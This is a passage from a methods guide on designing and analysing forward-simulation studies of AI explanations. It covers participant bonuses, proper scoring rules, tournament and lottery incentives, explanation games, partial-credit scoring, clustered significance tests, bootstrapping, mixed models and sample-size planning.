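Paying different amounts for different answers is harder to justify. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. One group earned $0.36 for each correct prediction of rearrest and $0.18 for each correct prediction of no rearrest. A second group had the amounts reversed, and a third earned $0.27 for either correct prediction. To earn the most, the first group should have predicted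 rearrest whenever its probability was above one third, and the second group only when it was above two thirds.

People in all three groups predicted re-arrest in 57% to 59% of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. They understood the payment terms, which 90% of them reported correctly afterwards. About 40% of the defendants were re-arrested, so someone in the second group who always predicted no re-arrest would have earned about $3.24 on 15 cases. Someone who was right 66% of the time, both for defendants who were re-arrested and for those who weren't, would have earned about $2.85. Fogliato and colleagues had raised the amounts for this experiment after finding no effect in a pilot about loan repayment.

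This suggests that slightly uneven payments may not ruin a study. Still, equal payments cost nothing extra and remove the doubt. If correct predictions of "bad loan" pay more, a participant who believes the model will probably output "good loan" might sensibly answer "bad loan", and the researcher would count this as a failure to understand the model.

### Paying for confidence

A confidence rating helps separate forced guesses from real knowledge, but paying for it can encourage people to exaggerate. Under a linear rule, for example, participants place a marker between −1 (certain of "bad loan") and +1 (certain of "good loan"). They earn points equal to the marker's distance from the middle if they are right, and lose that many if they are wrong. A participant who thinks there is a 70% chance that the model will output "good loan" would report this accurately by placing the marker at +0.4.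 But each extra unit of stated confidence adds 0.4 points on average (0.7 − 0.3), so the participant earns the most on average by claiming to be certain.

The quadratic rule, or Brier score, penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. If the participant states a probability r for "good loan", the average penalty is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

This is smallest at r = 0.7. A rule under which people do best by reporting what they believe is called a proper scoring rule.

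| Stated confidence | Average linear reward (higher is better) | Average quadratic penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used a linear bonus. Their participants answered 32 two-choice questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from, by moving a pointer along a scale from −1 to +1. The researchers calculated a score S by averaging the pointer positions, counting confidence in a wrong answer as negative. The bonus was 0.3 × S, or nothing if S was below 0.3. The paper gives no currency for this formula.

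Someone who was 70% sure of every answer, and right 70% of the time, would have S = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 by reporting honestly, which is too low for any bonus. By pushing the pointer to the end every time, the same person would have S = 0.4 and earn 0.12. Linear rules already reward overstating confidence, and the threshold makes this worse because honest participants can earn nothing. If participants noticed this, their ratings would reflect strategy as well as belief. The published formula also uses only the first of each person's two answers, given before seeing the AI's advice, so participants earn nothing extra for using that advice well.

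Quadratic scoring rewards participants for stating their true confidence, but only weakly. Someone who is 70% confident but states 80% raises their average penalty by only 0.01. If a perfect answer pays $0.50 and the penalty reduces this in proportion, the exaggeration costs half a cent per item. Few people would work out from a formula that they earn most by stating what they believe, so the researcher has to tell them plainly. The review by Kaur and colleagues describes a study in which the researchers did this in the tutorial and then tested whether participants had understood.

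For most forward-simulation studies, it is simpler to pay only for correct predictions and collect unpaid confidence ratings, which participants then have no financial reason to distort. Guo and colleagues did this in their toxicity study, asking for a rating from 1 to 5 after each judgment. Quadratic scoring is worth the extra explanation when confidence is one of the main results.

### Bonuses that reward the wrong answer

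The bonuses above all rewarded the true answer, because those studies were about people's own decisions. Copying their wording and promising money for each "correct answer" will spoil a forward-simulation test, because participants may reasonably think the correct answer about Carla is whether she repaid her loan, rather than what the model predicted.

On a balanced test of 20 items at $0.25 each, the two rules reward opposite skills:

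| Participant | Pay for the true answer | Pay for the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Always knows the truth, knows nothing about the model | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Always predicts the model's output | $2.50 | $5.00 |

The instructions could read: "You earn $0.25 each time your prediction matches the AI's output, even if the AI is wrong." A check question should describe a case where the AI is wrong and ask which prediction would earn the bonus. Linking the rule to earnings may also help with people who keep relying on their own judgment, as in the chocolate-bar study, but this needs testing.

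### Unequal stakes and accidental feedback

Every group should have the same bonus per item, number of paid items and instructions about money. If only the explanation group has a bonus, researchers can't tell whether the explanations or the money raised its accuracy. This can easily happen when they add a new explanation method to an old study and improve the payment at the same time. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by having every participant go through all four conditions on the same terms, with the bonus available throughout. Accuracy was 60.9% with the hints from their own method and between 48% and 50% in the other three conditions, and the bonus can't explain that difference.

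Payment can also give people feedback that the researcher didn't intend. If a running total rises by $0.25 after a prediction, the participant knows that the prediction matched the model's output and has in effect received another learning example. Even a single payment between two rounds reveals the participant's score, because $3.25 at $0.25 per item means 13 correct predictions. If the second round repeats the test items, a participant who learns of a low score may change answers because of the score rather than the explanations.

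In the re-arrest experiment, feedback had a clearer effect than money. Fogliato and colleagues told some participants the true outcome after each of the first 15 cases. In the next 15 cases, which came without feedback, these participants agreed with the AI less often than those who had received no earlier feedback. In one condition, the agreement rates were 66% and 76%.

Some researchers give feedback deliberately. In the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues, participants saw the model's output after each guess, even in the test phase. They needed it for their next task, which was to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that output. Every group received this feedback, so the comparison was fair, but the test items also served as learning examples. A researcher who wants to measure only what people learned beforehand should calculate the bonus after the last prediction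 and withhold all feedback until then.

### Participants who consult an AI

Online participants can ask a language model to do the task for them, and a bonus makes this more profitable. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested how profitable this could be by giving 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times. At $0.25 per correct answer, the average profit per task, after paying for the model, ranged from $2.66 to $3.92 out of a possible $5.00.

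The models were nearly perfect at addition but averaged only 27% at counting zeros. Belotti and colleagues therefore suggest using tasks that depend on perception when researchers can't watch participants. This defence is temporary at best, because someone who chose the best model for each task would already have averaged 93%, with at least 75% on the hardest tasks. The newest models tested date from March 2026.

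Even without a bonus, participants would be tempted to have an AI do the study. One who uses an AI to finish a 15-minute, $3 study in five minutes earns $36 an hour, even if every prediction is wrong.

The effect on a forward-simulation result depends on what people give the AI. If they paste in only the test item, the AI will probably answer the question rather than predict the model's answer, which on a balanced test pulls both groups' accuracy toward 50% and hides any benefit of explanations. If they also paste in the learning examples, the study measures what a language model can learn from the explanations, which may differ from what a person can learn.

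When Chang and colleagues introduced their bonus, they took precautions against participants using outside tools. Participants had to confirm repeatedly that they wouldn't use them, and the instructions warned that doing so could affect their pay. The researchers disabled copying and pasting of the questions. They looked for an implausible jump in accuracy and found only the 3-point rise. They also examined 66 cases in which someone changed a wrong answer to a right one after talking to the study's chatbot. In 63 of them, the new answer was the one the chatbot had given, so there was little sign of outside help.

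The last check works only if the study supplies an AI for participants to consult. Blocking copy and paste is also easy to get around, because a participant could give a model a screenshot, just as Belotti and colleagues gave their models images of the task pages. Belotti and colleagues also describe work by Celebi and colleagues (2026) with programs that complete whole surveys by controlling the mouse and keyboard.

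Belotti and colleagues propose two ways to detect AI use from participants' answers. One looks for changes in accuracy, because people improve with practice or get worse as they tire, while a model's accuracy stays level. This is hard to apply to one person's 20 predictions. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the difference in accuracy between the first ten items and the last ten has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the effects of ordinary learning or tiredness would be too small to detect. People who receive no feedback also may not improve during the test.

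The other proposal is to give similar tasks with and without a bonus, because the promise of money made no difference to the models. But it made little difference to people in the *ChatBench* pilots either: a rise of 3 points, or less than one extra correct answer in 20. Both methods could reveal a problem in a large sample, but neither is a fair basis for refusing to pay an individual participant.

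A balanced test can also give evidence of outside help when the true answers are hard for people to find. In the hotel-review task, someone with the usual 60% accuracy would give the true label on at least 19 of 20 reviews only about once in 1,900 attempts, so several participants scoring that high in a small study would suggest outside help. This check catches only people whose AI is good at the underlying task and who answer with the true label instead of predicting the model.

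The most dependable protection is to watch people do the task, as Hase and Bansal's experimenters could. If this is too expensive for the whole study, a researcher can supervise a small group working on the same items and terms. With 30 people, the group's average would have a margin of error of about 5 points, small enough to show whether the online results are badly wrong. The researcher can also ask online participants at the end whether they used an AI, after promising that the answer won't affect their pay. The researcher should decide how to treat those who say yes before seeing the scores, and report the results with and without them.

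## Prizes, tournaments and games

A tournament prize, unlike an accuracy bonus, depends on how the other participants do. Prizes are cheap and can make a dull task more interesting, but they can also reward people for giving answers they don't believe.

### Why designers hold contests

If 100 people each get 12 of 20 predictions right, a bonus of $0.25 per correct prediction costs $300. A single $100 prize costs a third as much and sounds more generous. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, add that one payment is easier to make than many, and that a large prize attracts publicity. The reward doesn't have to be money. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. A leaderboard can also motivate people who care about their rank.

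Games also offer enjoyment. Chu, Gillani and Makini (2020), in *Games for Fairness and Interpretability*, proposed public games in which players probe AI models, for instance by making small changes to a rejected loan application until the model approves it. They argue that games reach large and often broader audiences. They didn't test any games and left open how to recruit diverse players.

### How one switched answer pays

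Suppose 100 contestants predict a model's output on 20 test items. The top scorer gets $100, and contestants who tie for first split it equally. All the contestants have the same beliefs, and on every item they think one answer has a 60% chance of being right. If they all give that answer, they all get the same score whatever the model does, so each gets $1.

Now suppose one contestant switches to the less likely answer on a single item. That answer has a 40% chance of being right, and if it is, this contestant beats the other 99 and takes the whole prize. The switch raises the contestant's expected winnings from $1 to $40, although it lowers expected accuracy from 60% to 59%. With a bonus of $0.25 per correct answer instead, the same switch would lose the contestant 5 cents on average.

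Switching one answer is no longer an advantage if everyone does it. With five people switching on each item, many will tie for first place, and each person's expected share of the prize returns to 1%. Someone who switches two answers would then win alone if both are right, which happens 16% of the time if the items are independent. Competition can therefore push people's answers further and further from their beliefs.

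This can distort the comparison between groups. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being right in the baseline group and a 90% chance in the explanation group. If everyone switches two of their 20 answers, accuracy falls to 58% in the baseline group and 82% in the explanation group, so the measured benefit is 24 points instead of 30. If only the baseline group switches answers, the measured benefit is 32 points.

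Some contestants do reason this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, who modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. He was a skilled statistician, and ordinary participants may be less calculating. In the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people ignored a simpler financial reason to shade their answers. The switching example therefore shows what behaviour a prize rewards, but not how many participants would adopt it.

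### Contestants who are ahead or behind

Contestants usually differ in skill, which gives them different reasons to misreport. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses contests in which people report probabilities and the best total quadratic score wins. Contestants who are behind can gain by exaggerating their confidence, because this makes their scores more variable and gives them a better chance of winning. Those who are far ahead can protect their lead by understating their confidence.

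For example, suppose one contestant knows which outcome of each of 32 events has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and report 50% throughout. The informed contestant wins with honest reports of 90% if more than 70% of the events turn out as expected, and with reports of 70% if more than 60% do. Monroe and colleagues prove that adding events doesn't remove this incentive to misreport, contrary to the common belief that honest reporting is the best strategy in the long run. But in this example, misreporting only raises the chance of winning from about 99.9% to almost 100%.

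They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and are unsure enough about each other's reports and the outcomes. In a forward-simulation test with right or wrong answers, contestants cannot understate a probability, but a leader can protect their lead by giving the answers rivals are likely to give.

More test items make luck less important. Suppose one contestant is right 70% of the time, the other 99 are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best predictor wins about 7% of the time on 20 items and about two-thirds of the time on 200, but few participants would sit through 200 items. In the switching example, extra items reduce the effect of one switch on average accuracy, but they don't weaken the incentive to switch, because the contestants still tie on every other item.

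### Prizes that keep answers honest

The simplest remedy is to pay an accuracy bonus instead. A designer who wants to advertise a large prize can use a lottery in which better predictions improve the odds. Witkowski and colleagues propose one called ELF, in which a contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the other contestants)

Here n is the number of contestants and R is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct predictions. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others. Contestants can't change their rivals' scores, so they do best by maximising their own expected score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the element of chance is necessary, because without it no rule for choosing the winner can always make honest probability reports strictly the best choice.

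An even simpler lottery is to put all 2,000 predictions from the 100 contestants into one pool, draw one at random, and pay its author $100 if it is correct. The table shows what a contestant in the switching example would expect to earn under each rule, if the others don't switch.

| Reward | No switch | One switch |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for the top scorer | $1.00 | $40.00 |
| $0.05 per correct prediction | $0.60 | $0.59 |
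| ELF lottery for $100 | $1.00 | $0.99 |
| $100 if a randomly drawn prediction is correct | $0.60 | $0.59 |

The lotteries remove the reason to switch, but they do little to encourage effort. In the ELF lottery, someone who predicted every item correctly while the others averaged 60% would have only a 1.4% chance of winning. In both lotteries, each extra correct prediction is worth 5 cents on average, which justifies only a few seconds' thought according to the effort calculation in the previous section. A large prize may excite people more than its average value suggests, but a designer shouldn't count on this.

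Witkowski and colleagues also propose a version that is better at finding the best predictor, which holds a separate lottery for each item and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It guarantees honesty only if learning the outcome of one item wouldn't change a contestant's beliefs about the others. This condition is unlikely to hold in forward simulation, because someone who found they had misread the model's rule would doubt many of their answers at once.

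Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used these lotteries, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. Their method compares each contestant's predictions with a combination of the most accurate rivals' predictions instead of with the outcomes. This suits forecasting, where someone who gives a 6% chance to an event with a true chance of 5% scores badly against the outcome if the event happens. In data from a contest with 1,683 forecasters, WOMAC scores on some questions predicted accuracy on other questions better than standard scores did. The researchers give theoretical reasons to expect honest answers but don't prove that the full method produces them.

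WOMAC is a poor fit for most forward-simulation studies. A classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so there is no bad luck to correct for. Comparing people with their best rivals would reward them for sharing those rivals' mistakes about the model. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, the researcher can run it many times and score predictions against how often it gives each answer.

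### Which games are forward simulation?

There appears to be no published contest in which people study explanations and then compete to predict a model's outputs. In the nearest examples, either programs make the predictions or entrants compete to produce the best explanations. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) invites entrants to submit code that predicts how models will respond to hidden test questions. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest between algorithms that estimate a neural network's behaviour from its weights. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* asks entrants for explanations that help online workers discover flaws planted in an image classifier.

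Some forward simulation studies ask people to predict an AI's moves in a game. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), 86 people predicted which of 36 squares an AI would take next in a game where four in a row wins.

*Eye into AI*, by Morrison, Jain and colleagues, comes close to forward simulation. Players guess how an AI classified an image while the game reveals the parts that an explanation ranks as most important. But someone who recognises a train from a few fragments can guess "train" without knowing anything about the AI.

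Players in the next three games use explanations to reach some other goal and never state a prediction of the model's output, so these games are only related to forward simulation.

### ExAG and the choice to use explanations

*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ExAG, a game in which an AI picks one of 20 similar pictures and the player asks it questions to find out which. The AI's answers are sometimes wrong, so players can ask for an explanation, such as a heatmap or the AI's answers to related questions, to help decide whether to believe an answer. About 60 people in six teams played 206 games, with a cash prize for the team that won the most. Players won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations at least once, and 28% of the 49 in which they used none.

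This difference doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because players chose when to use them. They used them in 61% of the first 103 games and 91% of the last 103, so about 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the first half. If players improved with practice, games with explanations would have a higher win rate even if the explanations were useless. Practice alone probably can't account for the whole gap, since the win rate would need to have risen from about 20% in the first half to about 65% in the second.

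Other kinds of selection could add to the effect of practice. Explanations took time and points, so keener players may have been more willing to use them. Players who guessed hastily after one question also had fewer chances to ask for an explanation, so careless games were more likely to end up in the group without explanations.

In a second version, Ray and colleagues decided which games had explanations. They recruited 69 online workers, most of whom alternated between sessions with and without explanations, and reduced the number of pictures to five. These workers won 69.3% of games with explanations and 64.3% without, a benefit of 5 points instead of 19. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what explanations do, because the players' choices didn't determine which games had them. But the pictures, the players and the way explanations appeared also differed between versions, so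 selection may not explain the whole drop.

### The Alien Zoo

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) presents a game in which players feed imaginary aliens by choosing how many leaves from each of five plants to give them. A model then determines how much the pack grows or shrinks. After every second feeding, all players see a summary of their last two choices, and one group also sees alternatives that would have worked better. Players choose inputs to get a good result rather than predicting an output, though Kuhl and colleagues call the task a variant of counterfactual simulation.

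Each of the two experiments had 45 recruits. In the first, the growth of a player's pack of aliens depended on three of the plants. Everyone started with 20 aliens, but all the players without explanations ended with two, the minimum the game allowed. Players with explanations did much better. In the second experiment, growth depended on only two plants. Some players without explanations enlarged their packs, but the explanation group still had a clear advantage.

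A player can grow a larger pack without understanding the model, by copying the better meal that the explanation shows. Kuhl and colleagues therefore also asked players which plants mattered. The explanation group gave better answers in the first experiment, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the second, despite the large gap in pack size. The researchers suspect that their measure was too crude. In the second experiment, everyone in the explanation group recognised that one key plant mattered, compared with 57% of the other group.

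The prize may have added to the difference between groups. Players received $3, and the five best in each experiment received another $1. The paper doesn't mention separate prizes for the two groups, so players without explanations in the first experiment probably had no realistic chance of a bonus. Those who saw their pack shrink to two aliens might have stopped trying. Separate prizes would prevent this, provided players knew they were competing only within their own group.

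Kuhl and colleagues suggest that an engaging, interactive task may explain why they found a benefit when an earlier study of similar explanations did not. But the two studies differed in many ways. A better test would randomly assign people to a game or a plain version of the same task.

### Volunteers and people who stop early

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) shows how much recruitment affects who supplies the data. Participants played Quizbowl, in which a question appears word by word and players try to answer as early as possible. An AI teammate suggested answers with up to three kinds of explanation, varied at random between questions. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 enthusiasts through an online forum, with prizes for answering all 160 questions, and 40 paid online workers, who had to answer at least 20.

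After excluding people who answered very few questions, Feng and Boyd-Graber had 1,983 answers from 30 enthusiasts and 600 from 30 paid workers. The paid workers usually stopped after 20 questions. Seven enthusiasts finished the whole set and supplied 56% of their group's answers. The researchers adjusted for each player's ability, but the results still mostly reflect the keenest players.

Highlighting the important words in the question helped enthusiasts most, while paid workers gained more from seeing related texts that supported the AI's answer. A contest for people who enjoy predicting AI might likewise attract entrants who know more about machine learning than the intended users do, and favour explanations that suit those entrants. Repeating the test with paid participants would show whether the result carries over.

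Uneven dropout can bias a comparison just as uneven exclusions can. Suppose half of the baseline group scores 50% and half scores 70%, while half of the explanation group scores 55% and half scores 75%. The true benefit is 5 points. If half of the weaker baseline participants drop out, the baseline average rises from 60% to 63.3%, and the benefit appears to be only 1.7 points. Designers can reduce this problem by paying people for finishing and keeping the test short.

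### Leaderboards, teams and shared answers

A live leaderboard shows people when they have a lead to protect or are so far behind that they lose nothing by taking risks. If it updates after each prediction, it also reveals the model's outputs, as a running bonus total does. Publishing the ranking only after everyone has finished is safer.

Team play makes it hard to tell who has learned what. If teammates discuss their answers, everyone on a team needs to be in the same condition, and splitting six teams between two conditions would leave only three in each. One good player could then make a condition look effective. Researchers can still use teams to make a study more enjoyable if each member makes private predictions before any discussion.

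Contestants may also share answers outside their teams. AIMS lets its contestants share methods and code but not private test data. A forward-simulation study needs a stricter rule, because a baseline participant who hears how the model works from someone in the explanation group no longer belongs in the baseline. Giving people different test items makes copied answers less useful but makes a ranking less fair if some sets are easier. With an accuracy bonus, nobody loses a prize because a rival had easier items, so most of this unfairness is avoided if the researcher assigns the sets at random.

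## Scoring the predictions and testing the difference

Once everyone has finished, the researcher has a list of predictions that either match the model's output or don't. The researcher then has to decide how to express the effect of the explanations and how to judge whether chance could have produced it.

### Four ways to express the same result

In the detector study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the 12 students who saw LIME explanations correctly predicted the detectors' output on 160 of 216 items before seeing the explanations and on 139 afterwards. The table shows four ways to report this result, with the other two explanation methods for comparison.

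| Outcome | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after explanations | 64.4% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Change in percentage points | −9.7 | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Relative change (change ÷ starting accuracy) | −13.1% | +0.7% | +3.1% |
| Ratio to baseline (after ÷ before) | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

In a study with separate groups, the baseline group's accuracy takes the place of the score before explanations, as in Utility-K.

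Schoenegger and colleagues' "13.12% worse" for LIME is a relative change. Accuracy fell by about 9.7 percentage points, to 64.4%. A reader who took 13.12 for percentage points would think it fell to 61.0%. Hase and Bansal found a gain of 11.25 points for LIME on tabular data, which is a larger effect in points but would look smaller to a reader who compared it directly with the 13.12%.

Relative changes can also make equal effects look different. Among LIME users, correct predictions out of 72 fell from 49 to 41 with the detector trained on GPT-2 output, and from 57 to 49 with DetectGPT. Both drops are eight predictions, or 11.1 percentage points, but the published relative changes are −16.33% and −14.04%.

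Accuracy after explanations is misleading by itself because it doesn't account for how accurate people were before. The SHAP group finished 7.9 points ahead of the Anchor group, but it had already led by 6.0 points before seeing any explanations. It is safest to report the change or difference in percentage points alongside both raw accuracies.

### Partial credit when there are many possible outputs

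Scoring predictions as right or wrong works badly when the model has many possible outputs. In the 36-square board game used by Koujalgi and colleagues, 10 of the 86 participants got the first prediction right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. The first three scores show a floor effect, in which almost everyone is wrong and good explanations produce the same result as bad ones. The fourth shows a ceiling effect, because the AI had an obvious winning move.

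Koujalgi and colleagues propose measuring how wrong each prediction was. Their AI gives every square a value, its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing, which allows two kinds of partial credit:

- Loss in value is the value of the AI's choice minus the value of the square the participant predicted.
- Loss in rank is the number of places between those two squares in the AI's order of preference.

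On the first prediction, the AI assigned a value of 0.2118 to its best square and 0.2009 to the next best. On the second, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Picking the second-best square loses one rank each time, but it loses 0.0109 in value on the first prediction and 0.0427 on the second. Loss in value reflects how close the AI's decision was. Loss in rank is more useful when the model's values have no clear meaning.

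They also compare whole groups with the AI. They rank the squares by how many participants chose them and measure how well this ranking overlaps with the AI's. They had to modify an existing formula because it gave 0.57 to a group in which everyone was right and 0.65 to one in which some people were wrong. The new version gives 1.00 and 0.955. But it produces only one number per group, so researchers can't use the variation between people to test whether groups differ.

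The new measures revealed little in practice. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant difference between the eight groups, which had about 11 people each. Loss in rank showed a significant difference only on the first prediction (p = .042), where people who saw a particular pair of explanations were 15.4 ranks off on average, compared with 10.6 for people without explanations. With four predictions to test, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed data from 124 people who had predicted an AI's choice among four actions, and again found no significant difference. They say it is "unclear at this time" whether their techniques are good enough.

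Partial credit can also replace a floor effect with a ceiling effect. On the second prediction, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square, but the AI ranked that square so highly that they earned an A when the researchers converted ranks to grades. Partial credit may also reward knowledge of the game. Someone who always picks strong moves will lose little credit when predicting an AI that plays well, even if they know nothing about that AI. Balancing by model correctness solves the same problem for classifiers. A study that uses partial credit should include positions where the AI makes a poor move, and should also report ordinary accuracy.

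### Why 216 answers are not 216 separate pieces of evidence

Schoenegger and colleagues tested LIME's effect with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong and checks whether they changed equally often in each direction. Working back from the published p-values gives 38 answers that changed from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time, which gives the reported p = .006.

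This calculation treats the 55 changes as independent, but they came from only 12 people. A student who misunderstood LIME's colours could have got many answers wrong for that one reason. Answers to the same item are also related. Four students saw each detector's 18 texts with LIME explanations, and a misleading explanation could have led all four to the same mistake.

McCarthy (2007), in *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data*, compares two kinds of medical scan using results for 51 glands in 21 patients. The ordinary McNemar's test gives p = .034, but two versions that allow for several glands per patient give p = .090 and p = .128, so the difference is no longer significant.

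One of those versions is easy to apply to a forward-simulation study. If everyone answers the same number of items, its formula reduces to

X² = (Σdₖ)² / Σdₖ²

where dₖ is the net number of correct answers that person k lost. For LIME, the losses add up to 21, but the paper doesn't show how they were distributed among the students. If all 12 students lost one or two answers each, p would be about .001. If six students accounted for the whole loss, p would be about .02, and if three did, it would be about .08. The ordinary test gives .006 in every case.

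Another way to see the problem is to calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would contain as much information. With 18 answers per person and a correlation of ρ between the changes in any two of them, the effective number is

216 / (1 + 17ρ)

The correlations in the next table are assumptions for illustration, not estimates from the study.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of answers | Approximate p-value for LIME |
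|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216 | .006 |
| 0.05 | 117 | .045 |
| 0.10 | 80 | .10 |
| 0.20 | 49 | .19 |

These p-values are still slightly too low, because they don't account for the small number of people or for any correlation between answers to the same item.

The toxicity experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers is plausible. Participants had similar accuracy without hints but differed in how much the best hints helped them, and the estimated spread in that benefit corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06. The experiment used a decision task, so the figure may not carry over to forward simulation.

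The simplest sound analysis is to calculate one change score per person and run a t-test on the 12 scores. If the scores varied as much as those in the chocolate-bar study, the test would give p ≈ .03. LIME may well have made these students worse at predicting the detectors, but the evidence is weaker than p = .006 suggests.

Using a different version of McNemar's test would not solve this. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends other versions over the exact one, but its comparison assumes independent pairs. For LIME, switching to the standard approximation changes p only from .006 to .005.

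### Resampling people and items

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To allow for both people and items, the researcher follows these steps:

1. Draw as many people as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw the items in the same way.
3. Keep the answers that the drawn people gave to the drawn items. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if a person appears twice and an item three times, that person's answer to that item counts six times.
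4. Calculate the effect of the explanations, then repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Hase and Bansal used this kind of bootstrap, which is one reason their intervals are wide. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) points out that the method doesn't require a statistical model of how people and items vary. No exact bootstrap exists for such data, but according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), resampling people and items separately overestimates uncertainty only slightly.

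Resampling people still requires a reasonable number of them. The LIME students would have to be resampled separately for each detector, and resampling four people with replacement can produce only 35 different samples.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of explanations along with how much people and items vary around it. For a before-and-after study, it could be

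log-odds of a correct prediction = β₀ + β₁E + (u₀ + u₁E) + (w₀ + w₁E)

E is 0 before explanations and 1 afterwards, so β₁ is the average effect of the explanations. Each person has a value u₀ for general accuracy and u₁ for how far their benefit from explanations differs from the average. Each item has w₀ for easiness and w₁ for how much explanations help with that item.

Researchers often leave out u₁ and w₁, and so assume that explanations help everyone equally on every item. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found that this can lead to "catastrophically inflated" false positive rates. Guo and colleagues let the benefit vary between people but not between items.

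The full mixed model can be too complicated for the data. Scandola and Tidoni (2024), in *Reliability and feasibility of linear mixed models in fully crossed experimental designs*, warn that fitting may then fail, and that simplifying the model without a fixed procedure can bring back the false positives. They propose a step-by-step method instead. Mixed models are most useful when people answer different numbers of items or the researcher needs to adjust for other factors, such as the order of the rounds. These models give results in log-odds, which the researcher should convert to percentage points for readers.

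### How many participants are enough?

Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people in each of their four groups. They assumed that individual accuracy could fall anywhere between 35% and 95%, which gives a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The smallest difference that a one-tailed test would detect 80% of the time is then

(1.645 + 0.842) × 17.3 × √(2/50) = 8.6 points

The first number sets the 5% significance level and the second sets the 80% power. A two-tailed test, which can detect harm as well as benefit, uses 1.96 instead of 1.645.

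| People per group | Detectable difference, one-tailed | Detectable difference, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17.6 points | 19.8 points |
| 30 | 11.1 points | 12.5 points |
| 50 | 8.6 points | 9.7 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 150 | 5.0 points | 5.6 points |

A study with a dozen people per method could detect an effect as large as Grad-CAM's on huskies, about 20 points, but would usually miss anything smaller. Testing the same people before and after they see the explanations makes smaller effects detectable. If their changes in score varied as much as those in the chocolate-bar study, 12 people per method could be enough to detect an effect of about 11 points for one method, or a difference of about 16 points between two.

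Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. Under the same assumption, a change must be at least about 9 points to be significant with 12 people. If LIME's true effect were −4 points, any significant estimate of the harm would be at least twice the true size.

The standard deviation assumed in planning can also be too low. In Baer and colleagues' study, the group with fully correct explanations had a standard deviation of 23.7 points, because some people worked out the rule while others kept guessing. This raised the smallest detectable difference between the two best groups from 8.6 points to 10.3.

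Conventional effect sizes hide this problem. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports planning for a "medium" effect of f = 0.25, which required about 53 people in each of six conditions. In a comparison of two groups, this effect is half a standard deviation, which is 8.7 points if the standard deviation is 17.3 but 11.9 points if it is 23.7. A better approach is to choose the smallest difference in points that would matter and estimate the variation from a pilot. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed model to data from 57 pilot participants, used it to simulate studies of 100 to 500 people, and chose a sample of 300.

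*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same items, adding participants raises power only up to a limit that depends on the number of items. Suppose the benefit of explanations varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 16 items, the standard error can't fall below 20/√16 = 5 points, so even with a million participants, the study would have only about a 50% chance of detecting an average benefit of 10 points. With 64 items, the minimum standard error would be 2.5 points. To avoid tiring participants, a researcher can give each one a different subset of the items.

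According to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), a review of 220 user studies found that most didn't justify their sample size. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 128 papers that tested explanations on people, and 13 of those papers didn't report the number of participants.

### Telling "no effect" from "not enough data"

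A p-value above .05 may mean that explanations made no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test helps separate these possibilities because it checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues chose a margin of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. They tested each pair of groups for a reduction in accuracy, then tested whether they could rule out a reduction of 10 points or more.

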